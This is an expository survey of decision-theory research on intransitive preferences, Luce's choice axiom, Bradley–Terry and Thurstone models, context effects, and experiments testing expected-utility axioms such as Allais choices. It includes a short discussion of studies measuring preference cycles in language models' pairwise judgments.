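These figures do not show whether a few people had cyclical preferences all the time or many people had them occasionally. Birnbaum therefore gave four of the triples to 24 students and asked each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. After he excluded two students who seemed to answer at random, seven of the remaining 22 had significantly intransitive preferences at least some of the time, with estimates ranging from 8% to 95% of the time. Three of the seven satisfied the triangle inequality, so the test based on choice shares would have missed them.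 One of these three changed answers often in the first 21 sessions, then followed the same cycle on every triple throughout the last eight.

The true and error model's predictions failed significantly for three of the 22 students, including the one who ended with eight sessions of perfect cycles. That student's raw answers show the cycle without any model. For someone with an estimated share of 8%, the conclusion depends much more on whether errors are independent and preferences stay fixed within a session.

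Ranyard and colleagues applied models of how a cycle could arise to Tversky's lotteries. In one model, a person weighs the difference in prizes against the difference in chances, and the balance changes steadily with the distance between the lotteries. If d is the number of steps between two lotteries, the log-odds of choosing the larger prize are a₀ + a₁d. For the student who chose a over e only 15% of the time, the best-fitting values are a₀ = 2.52 and a₁ = −0.98. With these two parameters, the model reproduces the main pattern in ten choice shares. It predicts that the student will take the larger prize 82% of the time when the lotteries are one step apart, but only 20% of the time when they are four steps apart.

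For six of Tversky's eight students, Ranyard and colleagues found more support for a model that produces cycles than for any transitive model they tried, though the difference was small for one student. They measured support with Bayes factors, which compare how well models predict the data while penalising unneeded flexibility. For four of the six, however, conventional significance tests failed to reject at least one transitive model. The researchers also analysed four replications, for a total of 116 people. For about 20% of the 116, the weighing model did better than a rival model in which people ignore small differences, and its parameters implied a violation of weak stochastic transitivity or the triangle inequality.

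### Identifying preferences from response times

People usually take longer to choose between options they like about equally. In 2021 Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer used this pattern to prove that choices and response times together can reveal a preference without assuming anything about the shape of the noise.

The shape of the noise matters because choice shares alone can mislead. Suppose x seems better to someone than y by 3 units on 40% of occasions, and y seems better by 1 unit on the other 60%. She usually picks y, but on average x seems better by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units. If a preference means the average difference, she prefers x, but an analyst who assumes symmetric noise would conclude that she prefers y.

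The theorem compares how often the person has chosen each option by any given deadline. Let Q(x, t) be the probability that she chooses x and does so within time t, and define Q(y, t) in the same way for y. Then the data reveal that she likes x at least as much as y if

Q(x, t) ≥ Q(y, t) at every deadline t

and that she strictly prefers x if the inequality is also strict for some t. The proof idea is short. Larger differences produce faster choices, so the choices she makes within t are those where the difference exceeds some size c. The condition therefore means that, for every c, differences larger than c favour x at least as often as they favour y. The average difference must then favour x or be zero.

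In the example with differences of 3 and 1, her choices of x are fewer but faster, so the condition holds for neither option and the theorem doesn't identify her preference. It can never reveal a preference for the option she chooses less often. But if the noise is symmetric, the condition always holds for the option she prefers, even though the analyst hasn't assumed symmetry. This also holds in the standard drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option.

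*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) extends the theorem to people who may have no ranking. It replaces the difference in utility with a strength of preference v(x, y), which can be any number as long as v(y, x) is its negative. If the data reveal strict preferences for x over y, y over z, and z over x, no utility function u can represent them, because the differences u(x) − u(y), u(y) − u(z) and u(z) − u(x) add up to zero and so cannot all be positive.

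A mixture of utility functions cannot produce such a cycle either, because the average of several utility functions is also a utility function. If the academic with three rankings gives her first, second and third choices utilities of 2, 1 and 0, she chooses x over y two times in three, by a margin of 1 each time, and y over x one time in three, by a margin of 2. Her choices of y are faster, so the condition fails and the data reveal no preference for x. Someone whose preferences follow the cycle two-thirds of the time and its reverse one-third of the time, always by similar margins, will choose both options at similar speeds, so her data will reveal the cycle. Response times can therefore distinguish two people whose choice shares are identical.

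The theorem assumes that the noise averages zero on every pair and that its distribution has no gaps, but it doesn't assume a particular shape for that distribution. It also assumes that response time depends only on the size of the momentary difference, and in the same way whichever option is chosen. This last assumption can easily fail. A person may choose a familiar option quickly out of habit, or answer faster on days when she happens to prefer x. Her response times could then suggest a preference she doesn't have.

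### How many cycles the response times reveal

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments on transitivity. In the first, by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro, 60 people each made 960 choices between lotteries, seeing every pair 48 times. In the second, by Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people chose 20 times between every pair from a set of five lotteries while in a brain scanner. Both experiments used lotteries with a single prize, where a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning.

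In this analysis, a "cycle of alternatives" is any closed chain of options that the experiment allows an analyst to check, such as x, y, z and back to x, whether a person's preferences around it are transitive or intransitive. A chain counts as revealed only if the data reveal a preference on every pair along it. For the average person, 21% of chains met this condition in the first experiment and 54% in the second.

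On average, 19% of a person's revealed chains were intransitive in the first experiment and 14% in the second. These intransitive chains made up roughly 4% of all chains in the first experiment and 6–8% in the second. Weak stochastic transitivity failed on many more chains, 21% and 15% respectively. Response times confirmed only some of these failures as intransitive preferences, and the rest could be noise or intransitivity.

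One participant in the second experiment was a confirmed case of intransitivity. This person chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, but chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60%. The response times revealed a preference on all three pairs. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that most intransitive chains had this form. The person accepts a series of small trade-offs but rejects the larger trade-off they add up to.

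They regard their figures as a lower bound on true intransitivity, and argue that no model of transitive preferences and noise can explain the revealed cycles. But this holds only if the analyst knows the exact distributions of choices and response times. With 20 repetitions, 60% is 12 choices, and someone who was indifferent would choose a given option at least that often about a quarter of the time. Some of the revealed cycles may therefore be due to sampling error. The lotteries were also designed to provoke intransitivity, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often it occurs in everyday choices.

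The way options are presented also affects how often people's choices are transitive. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments in which some people violated transitivity even under the test that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. Choices were much more often transitive when the display helped people evaluate each option as a whole. This fits Tversky's explanation of how cycles arise. A person who gives each option an overall value before comparing them has a ranking, but one who compares prizes with prizes and chances with chances may not. Whether there is a utility function to recover can therefore depend on how the question is laid out.

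## The assumptions behind Bradley–Terry scores

A person can rank options transitively and still not fit the Bradley–Terry model, because the model also restricts how often she picks the better option from each pair. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived these restrictions, along with similar ones for larger menus, from a single axiom.

### Luce's choice axiom

Suppose a café offers tea, coffee and milk. Under Luce's axiom, an analyst can treat a customer's choice as two steps. She first settles on either milk or a hot drink, and if she wants a hot drink, she chooses between tea and coffee exactly as she would if the café had no milk. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, give the general form. If x belongs to a menu S, and S is part of a larger menu M, then

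P(x, M) = P(x, S) × P(S, M)

Here P(x, M) is the probability of choosing x from M, and P(S, M) is the probability that the choice from M is one of the options in S.

The formula for choice probabilities follows almost at once. Let v(x) be the probability of choosing x from the full set of options. Taking the full set as the larger menu and rearranging the axiom gives, for any smaller menu M,

P(x, M) = v(x) / (the sum of v(y) over every y in M)

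If the customer chooses tea 50% of the time, coffee 25% and milk 25%, she must choose tea two-thirds of the time when the milk runs out. The odds of tea over coffee are 2 to 1 on both menus. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The numbers v(x) are unique up to multiplication by a constant. If other numbers w(x) gave the same probabilities, then for every pair, w(x)/w(y) and v(x)/v(y) would both equal the odds of x over y, so w must be a constant multiple of v. Bradley–Terry scores are the natural logarithms of these numbers, so they are unique up to an added constant. The derivation assumes that the customer chooses every option at least occasionally, because an option that is never chosen would have v(x) = 0, and zero has no logarithm.

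### The product rule

Choices between pairs can never violate Luce's axiom, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out, because the only menus smaller than a pair contain a single option. The exact test for pairs is the product rule. If p(A, B) is the probability of choosing A over B, then for any three options

p(A, B) p(B, C) p(C, A) = p(B, A) p(C, B) p(A, C)

The left-hand side is the probability that three independent choices form the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A, and the right-hand side is the probability of the reverse cycle. Under the model, both cycles can occur by chance, but they must be equally likely. If p(A, B) and p(B, C) are 0.73 and p(A, C) is 0.60, the two sides are 0.213 and 0.044, so one cycle is nearly five times as likely as the other. This is the same failure as before, because the product rule is the multiplication condition on odds, rearranged. If the data cover every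 pair and no probability is zero, Bradley–Terry scores fit the probabilities if and only if the rule holds for every triple.

Many datasets lack some pairs and include some larger menus. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm extend the rule to any collection of menus by applying it to every closed chain of overlapping menus. Suppose an experiment offers the menu {a, b, c} and the pairs {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}. Neither Luce's axiom nor the ordinary product rule applies, but the data can still refute the model. If a beats d more often than b does, then under the model a must have a higher score than b, so people cannot choose b more often than a from {a, b, c}.

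Without the menu {a, b, c}, the three pairs would still identify all the score differences, but the model would fit any result because the pairs form no closed chain. An experimenter with a limited budget may therefore have to choose between comparing more options and checking whether the scores are meaningful.

### What the logistic curve adds

Luce's axiom is about choice probabilities and doesn't involve noise. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had based his 1927 theory of choice on noise. Its simplest version is a random utility model in which each option's utility is a fixed value plus normally distributed noise. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing x over y depends on the difference in their values, but the function that converts this difference into a probability is the normal cumulative distribution function instead of the logistic one.

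The two curves have almost the same shape in the middle but differ for lopsided choices. The table shows the difference in value that each curve assigns to each choice share, scaled so that the difference at 73% is one unit. The last column uses a third curve, the Laplace distribution, which matches a model of choice that the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969.

| Share choosing the better option | Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | Normal (Thurstone) | Laplace (Dawkins) |
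|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 73% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 6.3 |

All three curves rank the options identically, but they make a 99% preference anywhere from 3.8 to 6.3 times as strong as a 73% preference. Analysts usually choose the curve out of habit. *Revisiting the connection between the Luce's choice rule and signal detection theory* makes a similar complaint about cognitive science, finding that the choice between Luce's rule and Thurstone-style noise seems to follow the traditions of each literature more than any evidence.

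In principle, the data can help an analyst choose a curve. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they should choose A over C 88% of the time under the logistic curve, 89% under the normal and 85% under the Laplace. However, the analyst would need over 4,000 comparisons of A with C to separate 88% from 89% by two standard errors, even if she knew the first two probabilities exactly.

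### Which noise produces Luce's model

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, asked what noise would make Thurstone's theory agree with Luce's axiom. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley had already found one answer, the double exponential distribution, under which the probability that the noise is below x is

F(x) = exp(−e^−x)

It works because we can model the choice with alarm clocks. Each option has a clock that rings at a random moment, and the person takes the option whose clock rings first. If the clocks are independent and option x's clock rings at a constant rate v(x), the chance that it rings first is v(x) divided by the sum of all the rates, which is Luce's formula. If we define each option's utility as minus the logarithm of its ringing time, the first clock to ring belongs to the option with the highest utility,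 and each utility is the option's score plus double exponential noise.

Yellott proved that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, only one distribution reproduces Luce's model for choices from both pairs and triples. For pairs alone, other distributions work too. They are too complicated for anyone to choose as a theory of behaviour, but their existence means that even perfect Bradley–Terry data on pairs don't determine how people choose from three options. Thurstone's normal model avoids this problem, since no other distribution gives all the same predictions for pairs. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* shows that for every n, there are two different noise distributions that give the same predictions for menus of up to n options but can disagree when there are n + 1.

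If the noise can be correlated between options, choices cannot identify its distribution. For example, a person's mood might add the same random amount to the appeal of every option. Whatever distribution this amount has, it would never change which option appeals most.

Yellott also found a more intuitive route to the double exponential. Suppose a host offers a guest one cup of coffee, one of tea and one glass of milk, and she may take only one drink. If he instead offers three of each, her chance of taking coffee should stay the same. Among models with independent and identically distributed noise, only those with double exponential noise guarantee this, and only when the host multiplies every drink equally. If he offers two identical cups of coffee and one of tea to a guest who likes both drinks equally, Luce's model predicts that she will take coffee two times in three.

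### Red buses and blue buses

The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, and it is now usually illustrated with buses. In Bierlaire's version in *Nested logit models*, a car and a bus take the same time to reach work, and half of commuters choose each. The bus company then paints some of its buses red and the rest blue. Luce's axiom implies that the car, the red bus and the blue bus should now each get a third of commuters, so a third of drivers would switch to the bus just because of the new paint.

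Pairwise comparisons would not reveal this error. If commuters split equally between car and red bus, between car and blue bus, and between the two buses, the product rule holds and all three scores are equal. The error appears only when someone uses the scores to predict choices from all three.

The usual remedy is the nested logit model, in which similar options share part of their noise. In this example, the predicted share for the car is 1 / (1 + 2^λ), where λ measures how different the two buses are. When λ = 1, the model is Luce's and the share is a third. As λ approaches 0, the share returns to a half. The analyst must decide in advance which options belong together, and she cannot estimate λ from these three pairs because it only rescales the score difference between the two buses, which is zero here.

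### Similar options are easier to compare

Similarity also affects choices between pairs. Luce and Suppes attribute a well-known example to the statistician L. J. Savage. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for a bell. The child would always choose the second bicycle over the first, but still cannot decide between it and the pony.

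This violates strong stochastic transitivity, under which the child would have to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time. Strong stochastic transitivity holds in any model where the probability of choosing x over y rises with x's score, falls with y's, and depends on nothing else. Suppose x scores at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z. Then x is chosen over z at least as often as x is chosen over y, because z scores no higher than y, and at least as often as y is chosen over z, because x scores no lower than y. Both the Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's model with equal, independent noise meet these conditions. In 1969 Tversky and Edward Russo proved the converse, that if no probability is zero, any choices that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity fit some model that meets them.

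Models with correlated noise need not satisfy it. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study models with the form

p(x, y) = F( (u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y) )

where u is utility, F is an increasing curve and d is a measure of how different the two options are. In Thurstone's model with correlated normal noise, d is the standard deviation of the difference between the two disturbances. Similar options share most of their noise, which cancels when a person compares them, so even a small difference in utility decides the choice. He and Natenzon prove that choices have this form exactly when they satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity. Roughly, if people choose x over y 60% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, they must choose x over z more than 60% of the time. Strong transitivity would require at least 80%, and weak transitivity at least 50%.

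*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) states that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true under the paper's definition, which requires the noise to be independent and identically distributed, but not under the standard definition, which allows any joint distribution of utilities. Nested logit is a counterexample, and so is the academic who chooses between three meeting places, since her choices violate even weak stochastic transitivity.

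Chawla and colleagues asked seven language models to compare pairs of items, such as jokes or the populations of cities, and found too many violations of strong stochastic transitivity for independent noise around a single ranking to explain. The violations alone don't rule out a single ranking with correlated noise, but some of the individual cycles are harder to explain that way. In one, a model was asked whom a runaway car should hit. It tended to choose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete. This cycle also violates weak stochastic transitivity, so no moderate utility model could produce it.

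### How often people violate the strong condition

In the 1969 study, Tversky and Russo showed prison inmates in Michigan pairs of rectangles and asked which was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. When they compared the two smaller rectangles, they chose each equally often, so strong stochastic transitivity would require the 85% and 67% rates to be equal.

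An analyst using Bradley–Terry scores would read these figures as score differences of 1.7 and 0.7, although the true difference in area was the same in both cases. A large gap in score can mean that one option is much better or that the two are easy to compare. If moderate utility is the right model, majority choices still give the correct ranking, but the gaps between scores reflect both how much better one option is and how easy the pair is to compare.

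Choices between lotteries show a similar pattern. He and Natenzon describe an experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer with 21 male students at Caltech. For each student, the experimenters adjusted a risky lottery and a safer one until he chose each about half the time. They then added a third lottery with a larger prize and a higher chance of winning than the safer one. Students chose this third lottery over the safer one 95% of the time, but over the risky one only 78%. A 1992 review by Barbara Mellers and colleagues concluded that people frequently violate strong stochastic transitivity but often satisfy the weak and moderate versions.

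Relaxing the condition makes a model less predictive, because the model then allows more behaviour. But moderate transitivity still rules out much of the behaviour that weak transitivity allows. According to He and Natenzon's calculations, moderate transitivity permits two-thirds of the orderings of choice probabilities that weak transitivity allows when there are three options, but fewer than 1 in 17 when there are five.

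### Context effects in consumer choice

Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied three ways in which adding an option to a menu changes the odds between the existing ones. The first is the similarity effect, in which the new option takes most of its share from whichever option it resembles, as the red bus does. In 1972 Tversky tested for it with dot patterns, gambles and profiles of college applicants. Luce's assumption of constant odds held up fairly well for the dots but failed for the gambles and applicants.

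The attraction effect is more surprising. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported it in 1982, using products such as cars, restaurants and beers, each described by two attributes. They added a decoy that was clearly worse than one of two options but not clearly worse than the other. Few people chose the decoy, but it increased the share choosing the option that dominated it. In a later demonstration by Itamar Simonson and Tversky, 36% of people chose a Cross pen over $6 in cash. When the experimenters added a less attractive pen, only 2% chose it, but the share choosing the Cross pen rose to 46%. No random utility model, even one with correlated noise, can explain a real increase of this kind, because the increase violates Block and Marschak's conditions.

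In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when a new one makes it the middle choice. Simonson and Tversky asked people to choose between a Minolta camera at $170 and a better one at $240, and half chose each. When a third camera at $470 was also available, 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. The odds of choosing the middle camera over the cheapest rose from 1 to about 2.6, but under Luce's axiom they would have stayed at 1.

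Many later experiments reproduced the attraction effect, but mostly with products described by numbers. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that in a long series of studies the effect usually disappeared when people tasted a drink, or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of a quality rating. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn also rarely reproduced it that year. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect requires people to notice that one option dominates another, and to have no strong prior preference. Both conditions are easier to meet with a table of numbers than with a real product. In 2021 Trendl, Stewart and Mullett found no attraction effect in choices between films.

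The effect also varies outside consumer choice. In 2013, Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues found all three context effects when people judged which of several rectangles was largest. But in 2018, Spektor, Kellen and Hotaling found that decoys in similar tasks could make the option that dominated them less popular. The attraction effect occurs under some conditions, but it is a poor basis for a general correction to Luce's model, because an analyst would need to know how people see the options to predict even the direction of the change.

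### Prediction within a fixed set of options

Someone who uses Bradley–Terry scores doesn't have to assume that Luce's axiom holds for every possible menu. She may only want to predict choices between pairs from a fixed set of similar options, with no decoys or new options added. Under the moderate utility formula, this is reasonable if every pair of options is equally different, because d is then constant and, with a logistic curve, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Requiring all pairs to be equally easy to compare is stricter than requiring the options to be of the same kind.

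Suppose an analyst knew only that people chose the largest rectangle over the one of similar shape 85% of the time, and split equally between the two smaller ones. Using the model, she would predict that they also chose the largest over the third rectangle 85% of the time. The true figure was 67%, 18 percentage points lower. If she instead fitted the model to all three pairs, weighted equally, its predictions would be 78%, 74% and 57%, each about 7 points from the observed figure. That may be accurate enough for some purposes, but the 57% is for one of the two smaller rectangles over the other, so the scores would imply that they differ in size when they are equal.

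The largest errors thus come from pairs that are missing from the data. An experiment on mate choice in túngara frogs, which He and Natenzon also discuss, gives a similar result. Females chose call B over call A in 63% of trials and A over C in 84%. From these rates, Bradley–Terry scores would predict that females choose B over C 90% of the time, but they did so only 69% of the time.

The model fits other datasets better. Yellott reports that Luce's model, Thurstone's and Dawkins's own all fitted Dawkins's large collection of paired choices, made by chicks pecking at coloured targets, about equally well. This supports using any of the three to predict similar choices, but it also means that the data gave little reason to prefer one model's measure of strength over another's.

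In one experiment, two students sorted eight sounds into eight categories of loudness, with and without payoffs that favoured certain answers. *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (1978) reports that the results departed substantially from Luce's choice model, especially with the payoffs, but not significantly from a Thurstone model with logistic noise. The two models differ for this kind of task even though they agree about choices between pairs. However, the experiment is only weak evidence about what people want, because it had two participants and the task didn't involve preferences.

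Chawla and colleagues hid some of the language models' comparisons and tested which statistical model predicted them best. Each of their four tasks used a fixed set of 50 items of the same kind. They compared a single set of Bradley–Terry scores with a mixture of several sets, which also allowed for some random answers. The mixture often predicted the hidden choices better. In 8 of the 28 combinations of language model and task, however, it put almost all its weight on one set of scores, so the extra sets added little.

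For human answers to the runaway-car dilemmas, the mixture spread its weight across the equivalent of about 2.6 sets of scores. These answers came from many people, so the sets may reflect disagreement between people rather than inconsistency within each person. Either way, a single set of scores would hide the differences, even though the items were all of the same kind and stayed the same throughout.

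## Expected utility, and whether people regard their violations as mistakes

Bradley–Terry scores measure the strength of a preference by how consistently people act on it, so the result depends on an assumed noise curve. Gambles avoid this assumption. If a person would give up something for a 70% chance of something better, but not for a 60% chance, her choices show how much better she thinks it is, even if she never chooses at random.

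### Strength of preference from gambles

Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C. An analyst gives C a utility of 0 and A a utility of 1, then offers the person a choice between B for certain and a gamble that pays A with probability p and C otherwise. If the person is indifferent when p is 0.7, B has a utility of 0.7. The utility gap between B and C is then 7/3 times the gap between A and B.

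In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave axioms under which this method works for every gamble. Below, p, q and r are gambles, and λp + (1 − λ)r is a gamble that gives p with probability λ and r otherwise. In their modern form, the axioms are:

- Completeness: she can compare any two gambles, though she may be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, she likes p at least as much as r.
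- Continuity: if she prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good to her as q.
- Independence: if she prefers p to q, she also prefers λp + (1 − λ)r to λq + (1 − λ)r, for any r and any λ above 0.

Continuity guarantees that every outcome between A and C has an indifference point like B's 0.7. Independence then lets the analyst replace each outcome in a gamble with its equivalent chance of A. For example, an even chance of B or C is worth as much to her as a 35% chance of A, because 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Every gamble reduces to a single probability of getting A, and she prefers the gamble with the higher probability. In other words, she maximises expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

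These utilities are unique up to scale and origin, like temperatures. The analyst could have given C and A any two numbers, and the ratio of 7/3 would stay the same. Real people are inconsistent near the point of indifference, so estimating the 0.7 still requires a model of noise, but the noise no longer defines the unit of measurement.

As with Bradley–Terry scores, uniqueness depends on the form of the model. Raising e to the power of each gamble's expected utility would rank all gambles in the same order, but the result would no longer be an average of the outcomes' values. The ratio of 7/3 therefore describes the risks she will take. We need a further assumption to interpret it as how much more intensely she wants one thing than another, because her dislike of risk also affects the 0.7.

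### Savage's theorem and state-dependent utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that probabilities are known, as with dice. In 1954 Savage extended the theory to choices where nobody states the probabilities, such as whether to carry an umbrella. In his framework, a person chooses between acts, and each act gives an outcome in every possible state of the world. His best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, concerns two acts that have the same outcome in some states. A person's preference between the acts must not depend on what that shared outcome is.

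From this and six other axioms, Savage proved that the person acts as if she assigns a unique probability to every event and maximises expected utility, with utilities again unique up to scale and origin. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* points out that two of the axioms together require infinitely many states. An analyst can measure her beliefs by comparing other events with finely divided ones, such as long runs of coin tosses. If he saw only that she would rather bet on rain than on dry weather, he would learn that her probability of rain is above one half, but not its exact value.

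Savage's uniqueness result also assumes that an outcome is equally valuable in every state. Suppose a person thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, but money is worth twice as much to her when it rains, because she will need a taxi. If she gets x in the rain and y in dry weather, her expected utility is

½ × 2u(x) + ½ × u(y) = 1.5 × (⅔u(x) + ⅓u(y))

She therefore chooses exactly like someone who thinks rain has a probability of two-thirds and values money equally in all weather. The two are observationally equivalent, and Savage's theorem would assign both a two-thirds probability of rain. The same method works for any probabilities above zero, because an analyst can multiply a state's probability by some factor and divide its utilities by the same factor.

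The difference matters when their information changes. If a forecast convinces both people that the chance of rain is exactly one half, the person who used to think it was two-thirds will become indifferent between betting on rain and on dry weather, while the person who needs a taxi will still bet on rain.

### The Allais choices

In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that lead many people to violate independence. The table shows the choices as a lottery with 100 tickets.

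| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, risky | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. If they maximise expected utility, the first choice implies that

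u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m) + 0.01 u($0)

Subtracting 0.89 u($1m) from both sides gives 0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0). But the second choice implies the reverse, so no utilities can fit both choices. The table shows why independence forbids the pattern. Within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same under both options, and without those tickets the two choices are identical.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used a similar test with small sums. Participants chose between $10 for certain and an 80% chance of $13.50, and separately between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing. If $13.50 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, someone who takes the certain $10 must value it above 0.8, but if they then take the 20% chance of $13.50, they must value $10 below 0.8.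 About 40% of participants who had said they wanted to follow independence violated it on this question.

As in the experiments on transitivity, researchers usually pick questions that provoke violations. A 2022 review by Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko found that the Allais pattern is fragile and depends on the prizes and probabilities. But *Comparison of independence axiom violations across primates* (2025) reports that both people and monkeys violated independence over a broad range of probabilities.

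### How the display affects violations

The way experimenters display gambles can matter as much as the gambles themselves. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, asked students in Bonn to choose between these two:

- a 20% chance of €30, a 42% chance of €9 and a 38% chance of nothing
- a 20% chance of €30, a 38% chance of €9 and a 42% chance of nothing

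The first gamble is better, and choosing the second violates first-order stochastic dominance. This rule requires people to choose a gamble if it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amount. When the researchers listed the prizes and probabilities this way, none of 112 students violated dominance. Another 237 students instead saw the prize each gamble would pay for each number from 1 to 100 that a computer might draw. For some numbers, the worse gamble paid €30 and the better one paid nothing. With this display, 52% of these students violated dominance on at least one of two questions.

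However, the plain list did not make people more consistent in general. Compared with the other display, it reduced the share of students who gave different answers to equivalent questions from 40% to 27%, but raised the share who violated transitivity from 28% to 45%. A plain list can also make it harder to see that one gamble dominates another. In one of Nielsen and Rehbeck's questions, the worse gamble paid $1.25, $9 or $9.75 with chances of 10%, 5% and 85%, and the better one paid $1.25, $1.50 or $9.75 with chances of 5%, 5% and 90%. Someone who compares the prizes line by line sees $9 against $1.50 and may pick the worse gamble. About 60% of those who had endorsed dominance picked it.

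### Asking people to choose the axioms

When Allais gave Savage his two choice problems, Savage's answers violated the axioms of expected utility. Savage later changed his mind and wrote that he had "corrected an error". If most people would do the same, the axioms could still describe what people want, though not what they first choose. Allais thought there was nothing to correct, because giving up a guaranteed million is different from taking a slightly larger risk in a gamble that will probably pay nothing.

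Nielsen and Rehbeck tested Savage's view with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. First, each participant saw a series of rules, with coloured circles standing for unknown gambles, and decided whether to let each rule choose for her. Under the transitivity rule, for example, if she picked A over B and B over C, the computer would pick A over C. If she rejected the rule, she would make that last choice herself. Any decision in the experiment could determine her payment, so selecting a rule she disagreed with might leave her with a gamble she didn't want. The rules included six axioms, the opposite of each axiom, and six meaningless rules.

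Each participant then made 33 choices between lotteries. Afterward, she saw every conflict between these choices and the rules she had selected. For each conflict, she could change her lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

On average, participants selected an axiom about 85% of the time and its opposite about 11% of the time. Sixty percent selected all six axioms, but only 39% did so without selecting any of the opposites, according to the detailed results Nielsen and Rehbeck published with the paper. In the table below, the violation rates cover only people who had selected the axiom, and the last two columns show how often people resolved a conflict by changing their lottery choices to fit the rule.

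| Axiom | What it requires | Selected it | Violated it at least once | Changed choices to fit the axiom | Changed choices to fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | Take the gamble with better chances throughout | 90% | 85% | 29% | 44% |
| Consistency | Make the same choice when asked again | 85% | 46% | 79% | 43% |
| Transitivity | If p beats q and q beats r, p beats r | 83% | 43% | 66% | 0% |
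| Irrelevant alternatives | If p is best of three, choose it from any two | 83% | 38% | 78% | 14% |
| Independence | Keep the same preference after mixing in a third gamble | 83% | 75% | 34% | 24% |
| Branch independence | Keep the same preference when a shared part changes | 82% | 24% | 55% | 25% |

The violation rates cannot be compared across axioms because some axioms had four questions and branch independence had only one. The independence of irrelevant alternatives axiom is weaker than Luce's property of the same name, since it concerns which option a person chooses rather than the odds of choosing one option over another.

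People who had selected an axiom as one they wanted to follow violated it on 30% of the relevant questions, compared with 24% for those who had not, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the 468 cases where people's lottery choices conflicted with an axiom they had selected, they changed the choices to fit the axiom 47% of the time, dropped the axiom in 13% of cases, and left the conflict in place in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half of these violations were mistaken lottery choices.

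Some of the unresolved conflicts may reflect fatigue. In another version of the experiment, participants had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves instead of using a rule. They left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved, but 65% of their last ones.

### Comparing the axioms with their opposites

Some people may change their answers whenever an experimenter points out a conflict, whatever the rule. The opposite rules help measure this tendency. Overall, people changed their lottery choices to fit an opposite rule in 20% of conflicts, compared with 47% for the axioms. But *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data one axiom at a time and found a statistically significant difference only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

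For the other four axioms, the lack of a significant difference isn't always informative. The 43% for the opposite of consistency comes from only seven conflicts, so we can't tell whether people see inconsistency as a mistake. The evidence on independence is much stronger, because Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested that axiom in an online experiment with 500 people. Participants changed their lottery choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well.

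The online experiment included a test of how well people resist intuitive but wrong answers. Participants with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their lottery choices to fit the independence axiom as to drop the axiom (36% against 17%). Those with above-average scores changed their choices about as often as they dropped the axiom (27% against 30%). If violations of independence were simple reasoning errors, we would expect participants with higher scores to correct them at least as often as those with lower scores.

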